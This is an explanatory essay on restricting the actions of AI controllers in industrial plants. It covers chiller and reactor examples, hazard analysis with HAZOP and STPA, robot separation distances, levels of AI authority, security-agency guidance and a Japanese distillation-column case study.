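# Restricting what industrial AI systems may do, and what it costs in usefulness

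## What it means to restrict an industrial AI system

An industrial AI system is a program, usually trained on data rather than written rule by rule, that chooses or recommends actions for physical equipment. It may set the temperature of the water in a building's cooling plant, the flow of steam to a distillation column or the path of a robot arm. Restricting such a system means removing some of the actions it can choose or recommend. Plant owners do this to prevent harm, but it often makes the system less useful, because the removed actions may include some that would have saved energy or raised output. How much usefulness they lose, and how much harm they prevent, depends a good deal on where in the plant the AI acts.

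### The layers of plant control

The basic unit of plant control is the loop. NIST, the US standards institute, describes how it works in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook on the computers that run physical equipment. A sensor measures a property, such as temperature, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the target value, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, switch or motor. Then the sensor takes another reading. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

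Each local controller handles a small part of the plant. A supervisory controller above them collects readings from many loops and sends each loop its set point. Operators watch the process on screens, adjust set points and can take over by hand. Plants that could injure people or poison their surroundings often also have a separate safety instrumented system, whose own sensors, logic and valves bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a danger limit. Engineers usually keep this system independent so that a fault in ordinary control does not disable it.

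A chiller plant, which makes cold water to cool large buildings, illustrates the layers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one. Cold water runs through coils in the building, absorbs heat from the air and returns warm. A chiller, in effect a very large refrigerator, moves that heat into a second loop of water, which carries it to an outdoor cooling tower, where evaporation removes the heat. Each chiller keeps its outgoing water at a target temperature, called the set point. In most plants, hand-written rules determine the set points and how many chillers, pumps and towers run.

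The AI replaces those rules. Luo and colleagues, a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, tested a learned controller at a university and a mixed-use commercial building, and cut energy use by about 9% and 13% respectively. Every five minutes the program read 50 measurements and sent back 12 values, which were either set points or numbers of machines to run. The local loops moved the valves, and the building's management system ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this arrangement supervisory. An AI that appears to run a plant is often choosing targets for older controllers.

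The chiller trials used reinforcement learning, in which a control program takes an action, receives a score and adjusts its choices to raise its total score over time. The score was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. The program retrained daily on the latest data, and about one decision in twenty was an experiment, an action that looked promising but whose effect the model could not yet predict well. The old rules never experimented. Many of their settings had never changed in the historical record, and the facility managers had never had to specify, in a form a computer could use, which other settings they would refuse.

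AI can also run at other levels of an industrial system. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in seven countries, places predictive models anywhere from field devices up to site-wide supervision, including small models inside some local controllers. It places large language models mostly in the business networks above, where they often work on data exported from the plant. A wrong answer at that level has to pass through more steps before it can affect physical equipment.

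### Safety and usefulness

CISA's guidance reserves the word "safety" for physical safety, as opposed to the security of data and networks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to methods for overriding unsafe controllers, starts with freedom from harm or danger, then adds the stricter requirement that a safety-critical system be free of conditions that would lead to an unacceptable loss in a worst-case environment. Its list of losses includes death, injury, property damage, pollution and failure of the mission. Including mission failure makes it hard to weigh safety against output, because a cooling plant that does not cool would count as unsafe. It is clearer to define safety as freedom from physical harm to people, equipment and surroundings, and usefulness as how much the plant produces, how much energy it uses to do so, how good the product is, and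 how much of the time the plant is available to run.

Safety and usefulness are not always opposed, because an unnecessary shutdown can reduce both. It reduces usefulness because many industrial processes run continuously and, as NIST notes, operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. It can also reduce safety. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) warns in a digest of its investigations that starting up and shutting down are significantly more hazardous than normal running. It cites an industry estimate that incidents occur five times more often during startup, though the data behind that figure date from 1992 or earlier. The US Environmental Protection Agency's alert *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) gives the same warning about startup.

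A stopped plant is not necessarily safe, either. At First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, in 2002, a distillation column exploded and injured three workers five weeks after staff had shut it down. They believed it was isolated, but steam leaking through manual valves had kept heating the 1,200 gallons of chemical left inside. None of the CSB's three cases began with an AI or with a needless trip, but every needless trip adds another shutdown and restart, when the plant is more dangerous. A limit that shuts the plant down too readily can therefore reduce both safety and usefulness.

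### Four forms of restriction

An action restriction is any rule or mechanism that removes some of the actions an AI system could otherwise take in a given situation. The bluntest form is a capability limit, where the AI has no write access, tool, or connection to a certain device. In the chiller trials, Luo and colleagues left the order in which the chillers take turns out of the program's control, because its effects play out over weeks and those of the other decisions over minutes. They did so more for convenience than safety, but it still prevented the program from wearing out one chiller by always starting it first.

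The word "capability" can mislead here. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) uses it for what a model can work out, and uses "authority" for what the model may change in the plant. In his terms, a capability limit withholds authority, so an AI may understand a reactor perfectly well and still have no means of changing anything in it.

The next form of restriction is fixed bounds. The chiller program could request only chilled water between 40 and 52 °F (roughly 4 to 11 °C) and a condenser-water flow between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute. Such bounds are easy to guarantee because a computer can check each number against its range before sending it.

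Other limits depend on the state of the plant, so a command may be allowed at one moment and barred at another. For example, no chiller could switch on or off more than once in two hours. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 limits on actions and another 24 on measurements, such as a water temperature that had to stay below some value. To enforce the limits on measurements, the program predicted how each candidate action would affect the measurement over the next 15 minutes, added a margin for uncertainty and rejected any action that would break the limit. Because the predictions could be wrong, the team accepted occasional small violations. A safety filter is a related but stricter method that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to trouble.

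The remaining form of restriction is human approval, which makes an action available only when a person agrees to it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google's data-centre operators once vetted each cooling recommendation before carrying it out. Approval was coarser in the chiller trials, where an operator flipped a switch to let the AI take control and either side could end that control. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, uses the term "intervention authority" to describe who or what can modify, reject or replace an action. An operator who approves each action has far more of this authority than one who only approves AI control. CISA cautions that once the AI acts directly on the controls, a problem can escalate before the operators become aware of it.

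A penalty during training discourages bad actions without ruling them out, so it is not a restriction, though people often call it one. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, ranks the plant's requirements, with energy saving last, and gives the program a positive reward only once its action meets all the hard requirements. This makes bad actions unlikely, but whether the trained controller ever picks one depends on the training.

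### The argument for restriction, and two gaps in it

The basic argument for restricting an industrial AI system is that a controller cannot cause harm through an action it cannot take. This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on how the AI works internally. It holds whether the program is well trained, badly trained or controlled by an intruder, provided the limit is set somewhere the program cannot reach. Koelemij, who has spent more than 45 years in process automation, points out that process safety has always worked this way, on the assumption that any operator, sensor or piece of software will eventually be wrong.

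The argument covers actions one at a time, but several actions may cause harm together. Opening a tank's inlet valve is harmless and so is closing its outlet valve, but doing both floods the floor. Koelemij worries about slower versions, in which small changes to set points, each plausible alone, use up the plant's margin. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, makes the same point about software agents with the example of a drug synthesis whose individual steps are harmless. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents may jointly reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone, when some step needs something from each. The counterexample is deliberately small, and Spera grants that security specialists have studied the phenomenon for decades, so the proof is best read as a warning against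 checking permissions separately and assuming the combination is safe.

A restriction may also forbid the action that an emergency calls for. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies an engineering method for finding hazards to advanced AI, lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and the first is that nobody provides it. The two-hour rule for chillers protects the machines from wear, but it also prevents a controller from restarting a chiller it has just switched off when the afternoon turns out hotter than forecast. The result is a stuffy building, but a similar restriction in a reactor could have much worse consequences.

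The idea of a safe set makes this exact. The safe set contains the plant states from which some sequence of available actions can avoid failure indefinitely, and it is smaller than the set of states that look fine at the moment. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) illustrates this with a robot heading for a wall. At speed $v$, with a maximum braking deceleration $u$, the robot needs a distance of $v^2/(2u)$ to stop. If it is any closer than that, it is certain to crash, even though it has not yet touched anything. At 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance is 2 metres. Suppose an engineer halves the permitted braking to protect the cargo. The stopping distance doubles to 4 metres, and a robot 3 metres from the wall, which could have stopped before the new rule, no longer can. Restricting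 the available actions can therefore shrink the safe set.

The usual remedy is to leave any action the AI system isn't allowed to take to an operator or the independent protection system. This works only if they can act in time.

### Why a limit can cost usefulness

Let $A$ be all the actions open to a controller, $B$ the smaller set that remains after a restriction, and $J(a)$ the usefulness that action $a$ yields. Then

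$$\max_{a \in B} J(a) \le \max_{a \in A} J(a),$$

because whatever is best in $B$ was already there to choose in $A$. The two sides are equal when the best action of all survives the restriction. If the most economical chilled-water temperature on a given day is 46 °F, a range of 40 to 52 °F costs nothing that day. The same reasoning applies to whole sequences of decisions.

Some of that loss is worth accepting because only dangerous actions could have brought the gain. The rest comes from safe actions that the limit also bars. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) separate these two losses correctly. They count an action as safe if it is certain to keep the system inside the largest possible safe set, and they measure the best achievable result over controllers that take only such actions. A limit's permissiveness is then how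 many of these safe actions it still allows. Their ideal filter allows all of them and intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the safe set. They also warn that too restrictive a set may keep the controller from doing its task well.

Suppose the tank holds 200 litres, each valve can pass 0 to 10 litres a minute, the controller decides every five minutes, and running dry does no harm. When the tank is full, a combination of valve settings is safe only if inflow does not exceed outflow, which is true of half of all combinations. If each valve has its own fixed bounds, the most permissive safe choice is to hold inflow to 5 litres a minute or less and outflow to 5 or more, which allows a quarter of all combinations, or half of the safe ones. When the tank is half full, the worst setting adds 50 litres in five minutes and there is room for 100, so every combination is safe,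 but the same bounds still allow only a quarter of them. A limit that depends on the water level could allow every safe action in both cases, but it would rely on the level sensor.

The inequality applies to the best available action, which a real controller may not find. With fewer actions allowed, the search is faster. The chiller program had about a minute for each decision. On a coarse grid, its 12 values made about ten million combinations, which the limits on actions cut to about 100,000. A restriction can therefore help an imperfect controller choose better actions, even though it can never improve the best action available.

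Limits can also be too strict. During the trials, Luo and colleagues found that the limits sometimes conflicted and left the AI no permitted action, so the plant went back to its old rules. Several times, they also saw the plant under its old rules take actions that the AI would have taken if the limits had allowed it. They went back to Trane and had those limits relaxed.

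## Working out which actions are dangerous

Someone had to choose each of the 83 limits in the chiller trials. In a cooling plant, a missing limit usually leads to a worn machine or a warm building, and engineers can add the limit after the first complaint. On a chemical reactor or a robot, a missing limit may lead to an injury before anyone notices it, so engineers search for dangerous actions in advance. Two common methods are HAZOP, which starts from what flows through the plant, and STPA, which starts from the commands that controllers send.

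### HAZOP

A HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is a structured discussion of a plant's drawings. Engineers and operators divide the plant into short sections, such as one pipe between two vessels, and agree on what each section should do. They then combine guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", with properties such as flow, temperature and pressure to get deviations, such as "more flow". For each one, the team records what could cause it, what would follow, what already protects against it and whether the plant needs anything else. Layer of protection analysis, which often comes next, estimates whether the safeguards are enough.

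For example, a pipe might bring cooling water to a reactor whose contents give off heat. "Less flow" could come from a blocked filter, a failing pump or a half-closed valve, and the reactor would heat up. "More flow" can also be dangerous, though a team that thought only about keeping the reactor cool would miss it. Too much cooling slows the reaction while fresh material keeps arriving, so unreacted material builds up. If the reactor warms again, that material may all react at once.

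An AI that controls the water could also cause both deviations, even without malfunctioning. For example, a program trained to save water may request too little. The team therefore has to check every value the AI could request and consider blocking any that leads to harm.

HAZOP's weakness is that the team usually considers deviations one at a time. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) groups HAZOP with older methods that treat an accident as a chain of events, and argues that such methods miss accidents in which every part works as designed. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew that sensors did this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

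### STPA

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a ruined machine. They then list the hazards, which are states of the plant that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A toxic release is a hazard even if the wind blows it away from the town. The analysts reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the plant must not release toxic material". Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what, including the human operators, and go through the commands one by one.

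A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller does not give it;
- the controller gives it when it does harm;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the controller stops it too soon or applies it too long.

Each entry must name the circumstances that make a command unsafe. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never have built in a command that was always unsafe. An entry stays on the list even when a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may fail. Finally, the analysts work out what could make the controller behave in each of these ways.

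Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, applies the method to a small chemical plant. A toxic catalyst flows into a reactor and starts a reaction that produces heat and pressure, while water and a condenser provide cooling. A computer opens and closes a catalyst valve and a water valve. The hazards are a toxic release and a plant that cannot make its product. For the water valve, the analysis runs like this:

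| What goes wrong | Dangerous case | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The computer does not open the water valve when the catalyst valve is open | It must open the water valve whenever the catalyst valve is open |
| Given when harmful | It closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open | It must not close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open |
| Wrong time or order | It opens the water valve more than X seconds after the catalyst valve | It must open the water valve within X seconds of the catalyst valve |
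| Stopped too soon | It stops opening the water valve too soon while the catalyst valve is open | It must keep opening the valve until enough water flows |

Thomas leaves X blank because STPA produces the rule, but setting the number takes someone who knows the reactor. Suppose the reactor runs at 80 °C and becomes dangerous at 100 °C. Without cooling, it heats up by 2 °C a minute at first, then faster, because reactions speed up as they get hotter. If the heating rate doubles with every 10 °C, the reactor reaches 100 °C in about 5.4 minutes, rather than the ten it would take at a constant rate. If the cooling water needs a minute and a half to take effect, the computer has only about 3.9 minutes to open the valve. Above about 91 °C, restoring the cooling is too late to keep the reactor below 100 °C. In the terms used earlier, a reactor at 92 °C with its water off has left the safe set, although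 it is still 8 degrees below the danger limit.

The rules in the example also have a weakness, because they depend on whether the catalyst valve is open, but material already in the reactor can go on reacting after that valve closes. A computer could obey every rule in the table and still turn the water off too soon, so the rules need to take temperature into account as well. A teaching module from the University of Michigan (2021) describes why temperature mattered at T2 Laboratories, a Florida company whose reactor exploded in 2007. The intended reaction gave off heat, and so did a second reaction, in which the solvent broke down and released hydrogen. The second reaction became significant only at high temperatures, so losing the cooling was much more dangerous in a hot reactor than in a cool one.

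Analysts can look for missing circumstances systematically. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes a procedure that lists every combination of the relevant conditions and then checks each command in each combination. A train is either moving or stopped, and either aligned with a platform or not, so analysts would check the command to open the doors in four combinations. The list grows quickly as conditions are added. The chiller program read 50 measurements, and even if engineers sorted each one only into "normal" and "abnormal", there would be about $10^{15}$ combinations. Engineers therefore have to decide which few conditions matter, and that takes knowledge of the plant.

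Leveson and Thomas claim that the four kinds of unsafe command are "provably complete", but this means only that every unsafe command falls under one of them. Analysts may still fail to write a command down. For example, Thomas's teaching table has no entry for leaving the water on too long, which a HAZOP team would find under "more flow".

The evidence that STPA finds more causes of accidents than older methods comes largely from people who teach it. In one example Thomas lists, an earlier analysis of a blood-gas analyser found 75 causes of accidents, and a master's student using STPA found 175. A longer list doesn't by itself make a machine safer, but the student's list included nine scenarios that had led to a serious recall. A blind comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute is better evidence. An existing analysis had overlooked the causes of a real accident, and only STPA found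 the scenario that had happened.

The last step of STPA, explaining why a controller might send a dangerous command, is harder for a learned controller than the earlier steps. With an ordinary controller, an analyst can read the rules and look for the mistake. A learned controller has no such rules, and the chiller program retrained every day, so an explanation of its behaviour one day might not hold the next. The list of dangerous commands stays valid after retraining because it depends on the plant, not on how the AI chooses. Some causes also lie outside the AI. Koelemij points out that data may be authentic but too old for the decision, so that a command that was right when the readings came in is wrong by the time the valve moves.

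### When the danger lies in not acting

A list of forbidden commands can stop a computer from closing the water valve at the wrong moment, but it can't make the computer open the valve. If the valve stays open only while it receives a signal, the list can't prevent two of the four kinds of unsafe action, in which the signal never comes or stops too soon, because there is no command to block. It also can't prevent a late command, though it can block an early one.

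Engineers can sometimes redesign the command so that a ban works. If the valve stays where it is until it receives a separate "close" command, the cooling can stop too soon only if the computer sends that command, which a rule can block. The computer can still fail to open the valve. A spring that opens the valve whenever the signal disappears helps if the computer has crashed, but not if it is running normally and keeps sending a signal that holds the valve shut.

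A rule could forbid inaction, such as leaving the valve closed while the reactor is hot. This is logically the same as requiring the AI to open the valve. Enforcing a required action takes a second controller, either an operator or a protection system, that can act in time if the AI doesn't. A gate that blocks the AI's commands is enough only when the rule prohibits an action.

Bans can also cause omissions, as when the two-hour rule stops a controller from restarting a chiller. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, were blocked by software until it detected that the plane was on the ground, because using them in the air is dangerous. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water, the software did not register the landing, and the pilots could not use the reversers. The plane ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.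 Anyone who writes a "must not" rule should return to the first row of the table and ask when the plant will need the forbidden action.

### Turning a hazard into a number

A computer cannot check a constraint like "the robot must not hit anyone" until somebody turns it into a measurement and a threshold. For robots that work near people, one such threshold is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it.

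The international standards body ISO explained how to calculate this distance in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It has since moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot cells, and given the separation distance a binding annex (ISO, 2025). In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) found that the previous edition of ISO 10218-2, from 2011, listed the method but gave no details on how to apply it.

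Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the specification's formula:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

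If the person walks at a steady speed $v_h$, the robot moves at $v_r$, its reaction time is $T_r$ and it brakes evenly over a time $T_s$, the formula becomes

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s + M,$$

where $M$ is the sum of the three margins. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the reaction time is 0.1 seconds and the margins come to 0.2 metres. At 1.0 metre per second the robot needs 0.3 seconds to brake, and at half that speed it needs 0.15 seconds.

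| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot while braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 0.69 m |

Most of the required distance comes from the person's movement, not the robot's. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to walk. Halving its speed doubles the time each movement takes but shortens the required distance by only 37%.

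The result is only as accurate as its inputs, and the assumed walking speed matters most. For cells that cannot measure it, Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give 1.6 metres per second when the person is more than half a metre away and 2.0 when closer. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum of 0.8 because the workspace is small. With that study's other values and steady braking, the distance is about 0.35 metres at 0.8 metres per second and about 0.53 metres at 1.6. The lower speed may be reasonable for someone seated at a bench, but it is too low if that person lunges.

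Slow sensors and heavy robots also increase the safe distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, a 2023 study, used a laser scanner that took 4.8 pictures a second and an industrial arm that could take 0.512 seconds to stop. With the arm moving at its top speed of 2 metres per second and a person approaching at 1.6, these two delays alone require about 2.1 metres, before any margins or computing time. The stopping time assumed a full load of 25 kilograms. The test load was fifty times lighter, so the arm actually stopped much faster, and the system sometimes slowed it unnecessarily, as systems designed for the worst case typically do.

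For some machines, nobody can calculate the stopping time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a walking robot's stopping time depends on its balancing program and on where it is in its stride. Engineers can find a figure only by measuring many stops and taking the longest. Because the robot may walk towards the edge of its area, they must also limit its route and speed. If they change the balancing program, they should repeat the measurements.

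### Limits on actions and limits on conditions

A speed limit on a robot restricts an action, while a minimum distance restricts a condition, a state of affairs that results from the action and from everything else that happens. Suppose the plant is in state $x$, the AI takes action $a$, and $w$ stands for everything outside the AI's control, such as a person's movement or a change in the weather. The next state is $f(x, a, w)$. An action limit has the form $a \in A$. A condition limit has the form

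$$f(x, a, w) \in X \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in } W,$$

where $X$ contains the acceptable states and $W$ contains the outside events that the engineers have allowed for.

An action limit, like the fixed bounds on the chillers, applies only to the command itself, so a computer can guarantee that commands stay within it, although a stuck valve may not respond to a permitted command. Checking the condition limit requires a measurement of $x$, a model $f$ that predicts what will happen and a decision about what belongs in $W$. If the sensor or the model is wrong, or something outside $W$ happens, the plant can end up in a dangerous state even though the check passed. For the robot, $W$ includes people walking at up to 1.6 metres per second but not people running.

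The usual way to handle a condition limit is to convert it into an action limit that changes with the circumstances. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does this by rearranging the separation formula to give the highest safe speed at the current distance, rather than the distance a given speed requires. With the braking strength from the example above, a robot 0.8 metres from an approaching person may move at up to 0.65 metres per second. The computer can enforce that speed exactly, but calculating it still relies on the distance sensor and on the assumptions about the person.

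A simpler rule is often good enough. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where the robot runs at full speed while nobody is within an outer boundary, slows linearly as a person inside it gets closer, and stops when someone crosses an inner boundary. In the example, the formula allows no movement at 0.36 metres. With the inner boundary there and the outer one at 1.09 metres, the linear rule never exceeds the speed the formula allows. Halfway between the boundaries, it permits 0.50 metres per second and the formula permits 0.55, so the robot is slightly slower, but anyone can check the rule.

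Predicting people's movements more accurately can restore some of the usefulness a robot loses when its predictions are cautious. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, point out that the usual speed limit assumes that a person keeps approaching at constant speed and that the gap between them and the robot is smallest once the robot has stopped. Their method also uses the person's acceleration and predicts the smallest gap at any point during the stop. In a simulation of about four hours, using recorded human movements, a robot completed 41 laps of its task under the usual limit and 994 with one version of the new method. The difference overstates the value of prediction, because that version could also swerve around the person, while the standard one had to stay on its path. A robot that swerves may also hit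 something else. A second version, which limited how far the robot could stray from its path, reduced the average deviation by 63%.

### Limits on change

Some actions are dangerous because they happen too fast. Closing a valve suddenly can send a pressure surge down the pipe, and heating a vessel quickly can crack it. A rate limit restricts how far each command may differ from the last one, $|a_t - a_{t-1}| \le \delta$. This is still an action limit that the computer can guarantee, because it needs to remember only the previous command.

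But a rate limit can delay a necessary action. If the reactor's water valve can move by only 10% a minute, it takes ten minutes to open fully, and the reactor in the example has less than four minutes. The limit should therefore apply only when the valve is closing. Analysts using STPA will find this mistake when they check for commands given too late, provided they include the limit itself in the analysis.

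Slow changes can be dangerous too, because they add up. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight software limited the size of each nose-down adjustment of the tail but could repeat the adjustment. Suppose the AI may raise the reactor's temperature set point by half a degree an hour. After 22 hours, the reactor could have gone from 80 to 91 °C, where there would be almost no time to restore cooling if it failed. A fixed maximum for the set point would prevent this, as would a limit on the total change since an engineer last approved the setting.

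Neither remedy is enough when several set points affect the same margin. The AI might slightly raise the temperature and slightly reduce the water pressure, with both values well inside their own ranges. The margin here is the time operators would have to restore the cooling if it failed, which is about 3.9 minutes at 80 °C and only 1.8 minutes at 85 °C. An engineer could require the plant to keep this margin at three minutes or more, whichever set points the AI changes. This is a condition limit, so it depends on a model of how fast the reactor heats up, but it covers combinations of changes that separate limits would allow.

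## Choosing what the AI may read, recommend and control

Once a hazard analysis has identified which actions are dangerous, engineers can write a limit for each one or prevent the AI from controlling the equipment at all. Denying control is cruder, but it also covers dangers that the analysis missed.

### Five levels of authority

An AI system can have one of five levels of authority over a plant. At the lowest level, it only reads data. At the next three, it recommends actions to operators, adjusts set points within bounds, or drives valves and motors directly. At the highest, it takes part in a safety function, such as stopping a robot when a person comes near. The levels are ordered by how directly the AI's output affects the equipment, not by how much harm the AI could do. An AI that drives one small drain valve may be less dangerous than one that adjusts the temperature set point of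 a reactor.

An AI that can only read data can still cause harm when people act on its mistakes. CISA and its partner agencies give a hypothetical example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and the main risk is replacing equipment too early. Even with a good model, false warnings can outnumber correct ones because failures are rare. Suppose a site has 100 generators and one will fail in the next month. A model that catches 90% of coming failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy generators will give, on average, more than five false warnings for every correct one. Before anyone uses the model's predictions to run the plant, the owner should check how many failures it missed and how many false warnings it gave on the plant's own records from a period outside its training data.

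Recommendations are most useful where operators differ in skill. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, expects AI that suggests target values to remove those differences. But an operator may follow a bad suggestion. Before giving the AI control, the owner should have a log of what it recommended, what the operator did and how the plant responded. Operators mostly carry out the suggestions that look sensible, so even a long log will contain little evidence of how the plant responds to odd ones. An AI in control would carry those out too, but engineers can try them in a simulator.

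An AI that adjusts set points, as in the chiller trials, can do so every few minutes, day and night. The danger comes mainly from combinations of values that are each within bounds, so tests should cover the corners of the permitted ranges, where every value is at its minimum or maximum, as well as the middle, where the AI usually operates. Twelve values have 4,096 corners, which is practical to test in a simulator but not in a real plant. At each corner, engineers can switch off the AI and see whether the fallback returns the plant to normal, and if it doesn't, the bounds are too wide.

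Direct control removes the local controller between the AI and the valve. If the AI program freezes, the valve stays where it was while the plant changes, whereas a local controller would have kept adjusting it to hold the last set point. In return, the AI can coordinate valves that affect each other, which separate loops do badly. The owner should ask for tests in which the program freezes, responds late or loses a sensor, followed by a long supervised run in varied weather.

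Letting an AI take part in a safety function requires far more evidence. An AI that can tell a person from a trolley could prevent many needless robot stops, but if it misses a person, the protection meant to catch other mistakes fails too. Engineers usually keep safety functions separate for this reason. To show with 95% confidence that the AI misses fewer than one person in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent approaches without a miss, and they may have to start again if the AI is retrained. An AI that can only request additional stops is much easier to justify, because the existing protection still works when the AI misses something. The AI's false alarms do cause unnecessary stops.

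### What the security agencies advise

Voluntary guidance issued in December 2025 by CISA, Australia's ASD and their partners advises limiting AI's active control of plant equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decisions. It doesn't ban such control or require a person to approve every command. For AI that only advises, the agencies suggest sending its recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. For AI that changes the control logic, they suggest setting points at which a person has to step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

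The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the plant network, so that the AI has no standing connection into it. This works well for the first two levels, because the AI can use a copy of the data and an operator types in any change it recommends. An AI that adjusts set points by itself needs a route back to the controllers, so a strictly one-way design rules out the higher levels unless the AI runs inside the plant network. Running it there removes the path from outside but puts a complicated program next to the controllers.

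A third piece of advice is to define thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, covering both safety and poor performance. The right safety threshold depends on how quickly the fallback can act. Suppose the cooling has failed in the example reactor, which normally runs at 80 °C. If an operator needs three minutes to notice an alarm and open the valve, the alarm must sound by about 82 °C to keep the reactor below its danger limit. If an automatic fallback can open the valve within ten seconds, the threshold can be about 90 °C. The faster fallback therefore widens the AI's working range above the normal temperature from about 2 degrees to about 10.

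The agencies are blunter about language models, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants because AI can make up plausible but false answers. Better models weaken that argument but don't eliminate it, since a safety decision needs a failure rate that is known as well as low. The advice matters even for a model with read-only access, the lowest level of authority, because an operator who asks it whether a rising pressure is a concern is using it to help make a safety decision.

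*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is the closest thing to a successor. Australia's cyber security centre published it in May with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps by themselves, in ordinary computer networks, and refers readers to the December guidance for plants. It is stricter in one respect, because the agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would exclude most control of a chemical reactor. The agencies also want organisations to give agents autonomy in stages and take it back after failures.

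### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The best-described case of an AI moving up these levels is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to the chemical company JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Its liquid has to stay at a steady level and be heated with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Changes in the weather kept upsetting this balance. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the chemical company had tried and failed to automate the two valves involved, so operators set them by hand.

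In August 2020, JSR and Yokogawa began a project to have a reinforcement-learning program control the valves. Yokogawa had already tried the program on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulated chemical plant. The engineers built a simulator of the column from its design data and trained the program there, where the program's mistakes would do no harm.

Next, they compared its choices with past and live data. Yokogawa lists the questions they asked, including what the program did when problems occurred and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Operators then typed its valve settings into the control system themselves. This was a good test because the program was recommending exactly what it would later control. Operators could see how the plant responded to its settings, which past data can't show, and could still refuse them.

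The AI started direct control on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and the companies had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned. The product was good enough to sell. Some operators were nervous because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, and one of the staff got several phone calls asking whether it was all right to stop it.

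The staff told Yokogawa they were not worried, because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could stop the AI and return to normal operation. For these two valves, though, normal operation had meant a skilled person setting them by hand. The fallback therefore depends on the operators' skill, which may fade when the AI does the work every day. CISA and its partners warn about this loss of manual skill. Regular shifts without the AI would keep operators in practice but reduce the savings.

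After a maintenance shutdown, the program ran for almost a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported no problems and 40% less steam use than under manual control. The saving is large, but the companies reported it themselves, and it depends on how well the column was run by hand as well as how well the AI ran it. The lack of problems is weak evidence of safety. If serious faults occur at random, a year without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate higher than about one every four months.

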